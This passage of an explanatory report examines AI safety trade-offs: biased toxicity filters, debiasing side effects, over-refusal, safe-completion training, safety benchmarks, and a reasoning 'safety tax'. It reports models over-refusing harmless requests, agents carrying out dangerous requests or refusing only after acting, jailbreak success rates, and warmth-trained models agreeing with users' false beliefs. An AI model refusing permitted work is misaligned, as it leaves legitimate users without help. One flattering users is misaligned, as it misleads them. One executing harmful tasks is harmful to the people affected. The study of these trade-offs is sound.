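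Identity documents are riskier to collect than selfies because thieves can use them for fraud. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord announced that hackers had attacked one of its customer-service contractors and might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' government identity documents. The contractor had used the photographs to review appeals, including those from users trying to correct a decision about their age. Deleting documents quickly reduces the risk but does not remove it. A company that checked 10,000 documents a day and deleted each after seven days would still hold about 70,000 at any time.

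Face estimation can avoid storage altogether, since software can estimate an age and immediately discard the photograph, as Hanaoka and colleagues note. For a more certain answer, a digital credential can separate the identity check from the website:

1. A government office or bank checks someone's identity once.
2. It issues a digitally signed statement to the person's phone that the holder is over 18.
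3. The phone shows the statement to a website.
4. The website checks the signature and learns that the visitor is an adult, but not the visitor's name or date of birth.

The European Commission published a blueprint for an app of this kind in July 2025.

A statement that someone uses repeatedly can be used to track them, because two websites that share their records can match its signature. Issuing many single-use statements prevents this, but the issuer could still recognise its own signatures if a website shared them. A zero-knowledge proof prevents both kinds of tracking, because the phone proves mathematically that it holds a valid statement without showing the statement or its signature.

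For adults who can get such a credential, uploading an identity document to each website has almost no advantage, because the credential proves the same fact and reveals less. People without a smartphone or suitable documents would still need another route. Strong anonymity also makes cheating harder to detect. If an adult lends a credential to ten teenagers, their visits will look like those of ten unrelated adults on a website that cannot link visits. Tying the credential to one phone and requiring a fingerprint to use it makes lending harder.

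A service could also stop predicting age and require a credential from everyone who wants adult features. In the example with 1,000 users, all 900 adults would then have to prove their age, instead of only 90 of them. But the service would not analyse anyone's conversations, and the five minors whom the predictor missed would have to borrow or fake a credential to use those features.

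## Filtering and debiasing text and image models

Developers of generative models often try to reduce harm by filtering abusive or dangerous text out of the training data instead of collecting more data. They may also block such text in the output or adjust a model so that it repeats fewer stereotypes. But a filter for abuse can remove harmless text by and about minorities, and a model adjusted to treat all groups alike can give wrong answers where the groups differ.

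### Why toxicity filters penalise dialect and identity terms

A toxicity filter relies on a classifier that scores each text from 0 to 1. To train it, a developer has people read online comments and mark the toxic ones. Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, which makes the widely used classifier Perspective API, defines toxic language as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) also trained their own classifier. Its target score for each comment was the share of readers who had marked it as toxic, so the target was 0.3 if three out of ten had. The classifier was 96.8% accurate on new comments, but this average can hide many errors on comments about small groups.

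*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) describes two kinds of bias in toxicity labels. First, annotators unfamiliar with African-American English often mistake it for abuse. Second, many toxic comments attack minorities, so the names of these groups appear unusually often in toxic text.

Suppose 10% of all comments are toxic, but 40% of comments containing the word "gay" are. The odds of toxicity are then 1 to 9 overall and 2 to 3 for comments with the word, a sixfold increase. A simple classifier that treats each word as separate evidence would multiply the odds by six whenever the word appeared. If the other words in "my gay neighbour made us dinner" suggested a 2% chance of toxicity, the word "gay" would raise it to about 11%, and a filter with a 10% threshold would remove the sentence. Neural classifiers take more account of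 context, but they can learn the same association because they train on the same comments.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of this research, reports that in 2019 Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets. All five classifiers flagged African-American English as abusive substantially more often than Standard American English. The review also describes 2022 research in which readers with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African-American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Collecting more labels from the same readers would not correct these errors.

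### What filtering did to earlier language models

Some filters use a word list instead of a classifier. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) studied C4, a collection of 365 million web pages used to train several large language models. C4's creators had removed every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues estimated the dialect of each page using a statistical model built from tweets and census data.

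| Most likely dialect | Pages removed by the word list |
|---|---|
| African-American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other English | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

In a sample of the pages removed by the word list, only 31% were on largely sexual topics. Others were about medicine, law or politics. After filtering, African-American English made up 0.07% of the remaining pages. Restoring the removed pages would have raised this to only about 0.11%, so the word list worsened a shortage that mostly existed already.

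To measure the effects of filtering, Welbl and colleagues removed pages from C4 that Perspective API scored above a threshold and trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on the rest. The third column below shows how often a harmless prompt led to at least one toxic text in 25 attempts, again according to Perspective API. The last two columns show the model's loss.

| Highest score allowed | Pages kept | Harmless prompts with a toxic result | Loss on least toxic text | Loss on most toxic text |
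|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 44% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

The mildest filter removed 15% of the pages and achieved more than half of the total reduction in toxicity. Lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 removed most of the remaining pages and reduced toxicity by another three points. The resulting model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size.

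Filtering also reduced the model's performance unevenly. The unfiltered model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but filtering made it worse on text about women. Among the ethnic groups tested, performance fell most on text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. The model was already worse at African-American English than at white-aligned English, and filtering widened the gap.

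Human raters agreed that the filtered models were less toxic. But after the strongest interventions, they judged most outputs that Perspective API scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Of the most heavily filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay". Reducing the automatic score further might therefore remove mentions of gay people but hardly any abuse.

Loss can miss such a disappearance. Welbl and colleagues proved that if a filter on a model's output accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, then for a text of n tokens

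increase in loss per token ≤ −ln(ε) / n

If a filter blocks 99% of texts about women and lets everything else through, the loss per token on a 100-token text rises by at most 4.6 / 100, or about 0.05, even though women almost disappear from the output. A small gap in loss therefore does not rule out bias, though a large gap is evidence of it.

Xu and colleagues tested four methods for making GPT-2 less toxic after it had been trained. One trained the model further on non-toxic text, two steered its choice of words, and the fourth generated ten texts and returned the least toxic. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 1 in 20. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned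 minorities. The other steering method, at its strongest setting, raised the ratio of GPT-2's perplexity on African-American English to its perplexity on white-aligned English from about 3 to almost 400.

Crowdworkers who compared the models' completions of 100 tweets also found that quality fell further when the prompt was in African-American English, and the detoxified models tended to change the subject. Part of the overall decline came from using classifiers trained on comments to judge tweets, but all four methods relied on the same biased labels. Welbl and colleagues think less biased classifiers may avoid the trade-off.

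### Newer filters

African-American English is still scarce in training data. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites figures of 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major datasets and reports that filters still remove it disproportionately. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that open collections often both underrepresent and misrepresent the dialect. Later training can add to the problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* describes research finding that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, often give higher scores to mainstream white English.

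In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) tested seven filters on web pages collected in August 2024 and counted how many mentions of named people each removed. The five filters aimed at harmful language removed mentions of women at least as often as mentions of men from the same part of the world. The word list used for C4 removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. A classifier used to clean Dolma, a more recent open dataset, removed 0.9% and 0.3%.

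These losses are small, and some may be desirable, since the most common occupation among the Western women removed was pornographic actor. The choice of filter matters more than the averages suggest, because the filters disagreed about what was harmful. Only 36% of the sentences flagged by the Dolma classifier were also flagged by another popular classifier. Keeping only pages that resemble Wikipedia still left in more than 90% of the sentences that other filters had flagged.

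Stranisci and Hardmeier also surveyed 55 technical reports on language models. Developers in the early 2020s often published their filters, but most recent reports describe them only in general terms or not at all. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat these tests on the filters behind most leading models.

Filters for image generators block some harmless prompts and miss some toxic ones. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested prompts in five varieties of English, including Jamaican, Indian and Singaporean English. One filter blocked too many harmless prompts in dialect, while OpenAI's moderation tool missed too many toxic ones. Loosening a filter would let through more harmless prompts but also more toxic ones. The image generator handled the dialects about equally well, so replacing the filter might be enough to fix the problem.

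### When harmful training data is useful

Removing harmful data can also make a model harder to correct later. A language model represents a concept such as toxicity roughly as a direction in the space of its internal activations. It has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, define the entanglement of a concept i as

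max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

where each v is a direction of length 1. If toxicity points along (1, 0) and politics along (0.6, 0.8), their overlap is 0.6. Pushing the model 2 units away from toxicity then also pushes it 1.2 units away from politics. In a tiny artificial model, a rare concept became less entangled as its share of the training data grew. Li and colleagues therefore expected that some toxic data would make toxicity easier to suppress without damaging other abilities.

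To test this, they trained models with one billion parameters on the same clean data from C4, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. They then steered each model's activations away from toxicity as it generated text. The table shows toxicity scores out of 100 on two sets of prompts, and loss on ordinary text.

| Share of 4chan data | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
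|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| None | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| None | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it did better on all three measures than the clean model did with medium steering. Strong steering made it the least toxic model but raised its loss the most. When 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data, toxicity after steering rose again.

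The benefit also depended on the training method. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers reduced the ToxiGen score to 38.9 for the clean model and 27.5 for the model with 10% toxic data. Training on examples of good answers gave the two models similar scores, 39.3 and 37.6. All these scores come from Perspective API, so some of the improvement could reflect the biases described above.

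O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted to keep a model from learning facts that might help someone make a biological weapon. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list drawn from 24,453 specialist documents. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% to 9% of the total at each stage of training. A milder version used a classifier to check the documents flagged in the final stage, which cut the share removed there from 9.4% to 5.0%.

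The filtered models, which had 6.9 billion parameters, did about as well as guessing on questions about hazardous biology when they judged each possible answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability outside biology. The models still lacked the hazardous knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. The models were small and had not been trained as assistants, and standard tests may miss some effects of removing so many documents.

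O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the two results differ because toxicity is a tendency, while knowledge of hazardous biology consists of precise facts. A model can produce toxic text without having learned any particular fact, and it may need to recognise toxicity to avoid it. But it cannot easily infer from general text how a particular virus mutates, because only a small share of documents contain such facts. This fits the finding by Kandpal and colleagues that models answer questions less accurately when few documents contain the answer. The explanation is still a hypothesis, because the two studies used different models, data and tests.

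Filtering out knowledge also makes models less useful to legitimate users, such as vaccine researchers. This loss may be partly avoidable, because the filtered models could still use hazardous information when given a passage containing it along with the question. This is a weakness in a model that anyone can download, but a company that runs its own model could give only trusted users access to a database of the removed material.

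### Reducing one bias and raising another

Reducing one bias in a language model can increase another, as happened in Amsterdam when reweighting to correct for nationality increased the bias against parents. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four debiasing techniques to ten models. They targeted one kind of bias at a time and used StereoSet to measure stereotypes about race, religion, gender and profession. The techniques sometimes reduced the targeted bias, but they frequently increased others or made the models less coherent.

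This could happen if a model's directions for attributes such as gender and religion overlap. A correction along one would then also shift the other, which can strengthen a stereotype as easily as weaken it. *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* (2025), which promotes its own method, likewise reports that steering and pruning (deleting parts of a network) reduced bias but often made output less coherent and relevant.

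Instructions can also affect biases unevenly, even though they leave the model's parameters unchanged. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) measured how closely the biases of a prompted Llama 3 8B followed those of the original model. Asking the model to reconsider its answers weakened this link for nationality and physical appearance, left it about the same for age, religion and social class, and strengthened it for sexual orientation.

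More precise methods can avoid some of the damage, because a model does not always need to lose its knowledge of groups to become less biased. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, split the activations of Gemma 2 9B into separate features and switched off those that contributed to bias. This reduced stereotypes linking professions to race and gender, and the model could still recognise the demographic associations of names. But in questions about education, switching off features chosen by the same method increased bias, and a different way of choosing them worked better.

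A developer who tests only the targeted bias will miss such effects. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) measures bias on nine attributes, trains three models to remove gender bias, and then measures all nine again.

### When groups should be treated differently

In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini app from generating images of people, three weeks after launching the feature. Gemini had produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis, among other errors. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained the decision in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players may not want them all to be one ethnicity. The tuning did not account for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those for a specific type of person or a historical setting. The model also became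 more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

The demands for variety and accuracy mostly applied to different requests. A request for "football players" leaves ethnicity open, while one for "a white veterinarian with a dog" specifies it. Google could have met both demands with a model that distinguished between these cases. The failure came from applying the same correction to every request.

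In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can make such distinctions. They wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions in eight sets. In each set, half called for distinguishing between groups and half for treating them the same. Four sets concerned facts or law. For example, a US shop that bans headwear may refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap, but may have to accommodate a hijab. The other four concerned value judgments, such as whether a false assumption does more harm when it matches a stereotype.

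They used two measures. Difference awareness is the share of questions calling for a distinction on which the model chooses the correct group. Contextual awareness is

correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions made where groups should be treated the same)

Suppose a model makes 700 correct distinctions on 1,000 questions that need one, and 300 improper distinctions on 1,000 that don't. It scores 0.70 on both difference awareness (the share of needed distinctions it makes) and contextual awareness (the share of its distinctions that are correct). If debiasing reduces these counts to 400 and 100, contextual awareness rises to 0.80 but difference awareness falls to 0.40. A test with only questions where groups should be treated the same would show 200 fewer errors and no decline. Of the 37 earlier fairness tests that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 32 rewarded models for treating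 groups alike.

Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two popular older tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. Across ten models, the more capable ones had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness, so making models more capable may not solve the problem.

Wang and colleagues then added four debiasing instructions to three of the larger models. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation now answered that neither sex was. The exception was a set of questions about which religious groups could claim asylum, possibly because the instructions made the models less likely to deny asylum to both groups.

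Scores fell most on the questions about values, where people can reasonably dispute the answer key. One set, for instance, assumes support for affirmative action. The reversed factual answers are so far less open to dispute that they are the clearest evidence of harm. The experiment changed the models' instructions, not their training, and used models from 2024 and mostly American examples.

Instructions to pay more attention to differences had the opposite effect, improving difference awareness but lowering contextual awareness. Wang and colleagues think a single instruction is unlikely to specify when a distinction is appropriate. For factual questions, they suggest having models look up the answer. When a request is ambiguous, a system can offer a choice. For example, Google Translate translates the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor", whose pronoun has no gender, as both "he is a doctor"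 and "she is a doctor".

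## What safety training costs in helpfulness and ability

Developers train language models to refuse requests that could help someone cause harm, and many services add filters that check requests before the model answers. Both safeguards block some harmless requests. Safety training can also make a model worse at unrelated tasks, such as mathematics.

### Two errors in refusing requests

Deciding which requests to refuse is a classification problem, like deciding which loan applicants to flag. A filter can let a harmful request through (a false negative) or block a harmless one (a false positive). Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones.

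| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 950 | 4,995 | 5,945 |
| Answered | 50 | 994,005 | 994,055 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

As with age prediction, a low false positive rate can go with a high false discovery rate, here 0.5% and 84%.

A stricter setting might catch 98% of harmful requests and block 2% of harmless ones. It would block 30 more harmful requests and 14,985 more harmless ones, or about 500 harmless requests for each extra harmful one. That trade-off is not worthwhile if the harm is a rude poem, but it may be worthwhile if the harm is a biological weapon. A filter that was better at distinguishing harmful from harmless requests could reduce both errors.

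Over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, also affects some users more than others. Most people never ask anything that looks dangerous, but a nurse who asks about overdoses or a programmer who tests security software may be refused every day.

### Too many safety examples

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) showed that the open models of the time needed little safety training and that developers could easily overdo it. They fine-tuned three small models on 20,000 general instructions plus 100 to 2,000 harmful instructions, each paired with a safe response, usually a refusal. Without safety examples, one model responded unsafely to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples, less than 5% of the total, made responses much less harmful.

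The researchers also asked 50 harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as "shoot" in "Where can I shoot a photo?" After training on 2,000 safety examples, the smaller LLaMA model was overly cautious in answering more than half of them. A model that has seen such words mainly in harmful requests can learn to treat the words themselves as signs of harm, much as toxicity filters learn to flag the names of minorities.

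General ability tests did not reveal the problem. The model scored 77.2% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, without safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000 of them. A developer who checked only such tests and the rate of harmful responses would have concluded that more safety examples were always better.

The 50 questions came from an early version of XSTest, a test that now has 450 prompts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page lists the test as saturated, which usually means leading models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. Newer models therefore probably make few mistakes this obvious, but requests that really could be either harmless or harmful remain difficult.

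### Judging the answer instead of the request

Someone who asks what electric current will ignite a pyrotechnic charge could be preparing a fireworks display or building a bomb. OpenAI had trained its o3 model either to comply or to refuse, and o3 treated one such question as harmless and answered it in full. GPT-5 withheld the figures but named the relevant safety standards, recommended checking the manufacturer's data and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

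Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the training behind this change. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In a second stage, it writes its own responses, and two other models score each one from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness (h) and one for compliance with OpenAI's safety policy (s). The reward is

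r = h × s

A response can count as helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives. The invented scores below show why it matters that the formula multiplies the two numbers instead of averaging them.

| Response to a risky question | Helpfulness | Safety | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
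| General advice and alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores gives dangerous instructions no reward, however useful they are, whereas averaging the scores would reward them almost as much as a bare refusal. A bare refusal also gets little reward under multiplication, so training encourages the model to offer safe help instead.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training by comparing two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users and had another model grade the responses. Safe-completion training made responses to ambiguous prompts safer. Safety stayed about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious prompts, except for a small decline on malicious prompts about illegal activity. Among safe responses, average helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point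 scale for malicious prompts and slightly for the others.

The large gain on malicious prompts is less impressive than it looks, because a model could gain a point or two by refusing more constructively. The scale gave a bare refusal 1 point, safety information 2 points and suitable alternatives 3 points. The gains on harmless and ambiguous prompts are better evidence that fewer legitimate users were left without help, but they were small in this controlled comparison.

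Human reviewers also compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. OpenAI had recently changed its safety policy to allow general information about wrongdoing. The reviewers did not see this policy, so their comparisons were a partly independent check.

| Model | Responses rated safe | Judged more helpful than its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Test model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Test model, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
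| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (safe-completion training) | 90% | 56% |

The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking is closer to real use, but the two models differ in many other ways. GPT-5 Thinking's mistakes were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of its unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

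These results suggest that, for many requests, training a model to either comply fully or refuse sacrificed safety or helpfulness unnecessarily. Even with the improvement, the two goals conflict, since a licensed fireworks technician still has to look up the figures elsewhere.

### One score for both errors

A model that refused everything would get full marks on a test made up only of harmful requests. On 1 December 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index that also counts harmless requests. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) says the index uses five evaluations and pairs harmful requests with harmless ones about the same kind of harm. It combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless requests answered, and gives the first more weight because the harms are so serious.

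The relative weight given to refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones can decide which model ranks higher. Suppose model X refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while model Y refuses 85% and answers 98%. Y has the higher average if the two rates count equally, but X does if refusals count twice as much.

| Weight on refusals | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
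| One half | 87.5 | 91.5 |
| Two-thirds | 90.0 | 89.3 |

No measurement can settle which weight is right, because the weight expresses how many needless refusals are worth accepting to prevent one harmful answer. With a weight of two-thirds on refusing harmful requests, refusing one percentage point more of them counts as much as answering two points more of the harmless ones. If a service receives 1,000 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones that resemble them, those changes are 10 and 200 requests, so one harmful answer counts as much as 20 needless refusals. With only 1,000 harmless lookalikes, it would count as much as two. Because services receive different mixes of requests, the same weight can imply very different trade-offs for a children's homework service and a laboratory's chemistry assistant.

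Artificial Analysis limited the first version to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the correct response is a matter of judgement, and privacy, where it depends heavily on context. This makes it easier to defend giving refusals a high weight, but readers can learn little from the ranking about how models handle contested requests.

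For the index, Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own computers without safety filters. These conditions match what a determined wrongdoer would encounter, but a gap between a proprietary and an open model may be due to a filter rather than to the model's training.

In other recent tests, models differed widely on harmful requests alone. The security company Gray Swan attacks models with prompts designed to make them help with chemical or biological weapons. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons has a 1.4% chance of success against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Gemini 4 Neon's figure for biological weapons is 6.2%.

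In early December 2026, the testing company Arena published results for 15 open-weight models working as agents, which can use software tools as well as write text. The Chinese news report *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (凤凰网, 2026) describes the test. Arena selected 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and ran each five times on every model in an offline environment. On average, the models carried out the request in about 15% of runs. The rate was 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small, 8.4% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. In 29.5% of cases, a model refused only after taking some action, so a count of refusals can make an agent look safer than it is.

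Neither test includes harmless requests, so the low figures for GPT-6.2 Astra and Inkling 2 Small could mean either that the models judge chemistry questions well or that they refuse too many of them.

### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

A service can make false positives less harmful by giving people a weaker answer instead of none. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

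In the example with 1,000,000 requests, the weaker model would then answer the 4,995 harmless requests that the filter caught. If it could satisfy 70% of them, about 1,500 would still lack adequate help. Because each false positive would do less damage, the company could use the stricter setting, which catches 980 harmful requests and 19,980 harmless ones. About 6,000 of those harmless requests would get an inadequate answer. Compared with the original filter and outright refusals, the company would catch 30 more harmful requests and fail about 1,000 more harmless ones, or 33 for each extra harmful request. If the company used the stricter setting but still refused every request it caught, that ratio would be 500.

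Routing protects against harmful requests only if the weaker model refuses them or lacks the ability to help with them. Harmful requests that the filter misses still reach the stronger model.

### Advice that helps both sides

Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, used game theory to study when a very capable AI can avoid the conflict between safety and helpfulness by finding advice that helps well-meaning people and nobody else. Their model has three players: a defender, an attacker and an AI that gives advice. The defender and the attacker choose strategies at the same time, and whatever one gains the other loses. The AI can work out the best strategies, but the other two cannot always do so without help.

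A small example shows how advice to one side helps the other. A building has a vault and a shop, and one guard can protect only one of them at a time. A thief who attacks an unguarded vault takes 3 units, one who attacks an unguarded shop takes 1, and one who meets the guard takes nothing. If the guard protects the vault with probability p, an attack on the vault costs the defender 3 × (1 − p) on average and an attack on the shop costs p. The best strategy makes these equal:

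3 × (1 − p) = p, so p = 0.75

The thief's best strategy makes the expected takings the same wherever the guard is. If the thief attacks the vault with probability q, the takings are 1 − q when the guard is at the vault and 3q when the guard is at the shop:

1 − q = 3q, so q = 0.25

In a game with thousands of options, the hard part is finding the ones worth using. Advice to the defender reveals which ones those are. Once the attacker knows the defender's best strategy, he can find his own by solving a set of linear equations, which is much easier.

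Mattsson and colleagues proved that three conditions cannot all hold:

- **Maximal helpfulness.** In every game, the AI gives the defender enough information to work out her best strategy.
- **Some limit on harm.** In at least one game, the attacker does not have enough information to work out his.
- **Public advice.** Both players receive the same advice and everything they need to interpret it.

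The theorem covers games without a certain kind of tie, a condition that almost all games meet. It assumes the attacker can solve every problem the defender can, as well as the linear equations. The AI cannot tell the two players apart, and the defender has no secret key to decode a private message.

The first condition is demanding and the second is weak. An AI that withheld full help in only a few games might satisfy the other two conditions, and the theorem does not determine how much help it would have to withhold. The thief's knowledge endangers defenders who never receive the advice or do not follow it. A defender who follows the advice in the example loses 0.75 units on average wherever the thief attacks, so the thief's knowledge does not hurt her.

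A second version of the model concerns facts instead of calculations, and its result depends on the facts. Suppose a treasure lies in one of two places and each player searches one of them. If only one player finds the treasure, that player keeps it; otherwise each gets half its value. Without advice, each player gets half on average. Telling only the defender where to look raises her average share to three-quarters, but telling both players leaves it at half. In another game, two of four equally likely facts help only the defender and two help only the attacker. An AI that announces only the facts that help the defender raises her average payoff from one-half to three-quarters, even though the attacker hears the announcements too.

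The theorem does not apply to private advice, which does not meet the third condition. An AI company can approximate private advice by checking who its users are. Mattsson and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic have initially given only approved parties access to some frontier models. The protection depends on how reliable the checks are, since an attacker gains from passing as a defender. Checks also require personal data, as age checks do, and exclude legitimate users who cannot prove their purpose.

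Even private advice can leave the player who receives it worse off when the players' interests are not exactly opposed. In one game that Mattsson and colleagues constructed, the defender gets 3 units without the AI's advice but only 2 with it, because the attacker expects her to be well informed and changes tactics.

### Losses in reasoning

Safety training can also affect how models handle harmless requests. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering. They took models that other teams had trained to reason and gave each five passes of safety training on 1,000 harmful questions with refusals. Of the two datasets they used, DirectRefusal paired every question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and an immediate refusal, while SafeChain contained long reasoning.

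The table shows results for the model s1.1-32B. Accuracy is the average on three tests of mathematics and science, and the last column is the share of 1,000 harmful questions that received a harmful answer.

| Stage | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training and SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
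| After reasoning training and DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Reasoning training made the model more accurate but also much more likely to answer harmful questions. DirectRefusal then almost eliminated harmful answers, but left the model less accurate than it was before reasoning training. None of the four versions beats another on both accuracy and safety, so all four are on the Pareto frontier.

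The loss of accuracy varied with the model and the training data. On a second model, DeepSeek32B, SafeChain lowered accuracy on graduate-level science questions by only one percentage point, but it reduced harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the loss was small because SafeChain's examples came from a related DeepSeek model and so resembled what DeepSeek32B already wrote. On a third model, LIMO32B, SafeChain cut accuracy from 49.5% to 41.4%, while harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. The SafeChain version of LIMO32B was a dominated option because the original model did better on both measures.

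These losses are much larger than those in Bianchi and colleagues' tests, where benchmark scores hardly changed. One likely reason is that Bianchi and colleagues mixed their safety examples with 20,000 general ones, while Huang and colleagues used only safety examples in the final stage of training. A model trained on 1,000 short, identical chains of thought in a row may learn to reason briefly about everything. Bianchi and colleagues' benchmarks also required less reasoning, so they might not have detected a similar loss.

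Later work tries to reduce this loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several attempts, including one that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training. It also cites Zhang and colleagues' finding that safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and reasoning. DirectRefusal's short reasoning did damage, but that may be because it was the same every time. *SAVeR²* (2026) proposes choosing training examples of moderate difficulty and rewarding the model for results that a program can check, aiming to improve safety without weakening other abilities.

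Researchers still dispute how much of the loss these methods can remove. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that the methods available then reduced the loss but left a slight one. It also describes similar losses in models that do not reason at length. Lin and colleagues found that training on human preferences made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering. They found that the most effective remedy was model merging, which combines the parameters of different versions of a model.

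### Warmth and factual errors

Many companies also train chatbots to sound friendly and caring. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested whether this affects accuracy. They took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations and had the chatbot's replies rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They then used the result to fine-tune five models, ranging from a Llama model with eight billion parameters to GPT-4o.

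| Test | Increase in error rate after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medical questions | 8.6 points |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.2 points |
| Trivia | 4.9 points |

The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, so these are large changes. The gap in error rates between the warm and original models was largest when users seemed most vulnerable, growing to 11.9 points when a message also expressed sadness. When a user stated a false belief along with the question, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', often because they agreed with the user.

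Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with changes in error rates ranging from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but this explained little of the difference. Simply instructing a model to be warm had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

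Standard checks would not have revealed the problem, because scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics stayed about the same for nearly every model, and the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

A reply can be both kind and correct, so this conflict between warmth and accuracy probably comes from the training method. People often soften unwelcome truths to spare feelings, and a model that learns a caring style from human text may also learn that habit. The experiment trained for warmth alone and did not test rewarding warmth and accuracy together, as safe-completion training does with helpfulness and safety.

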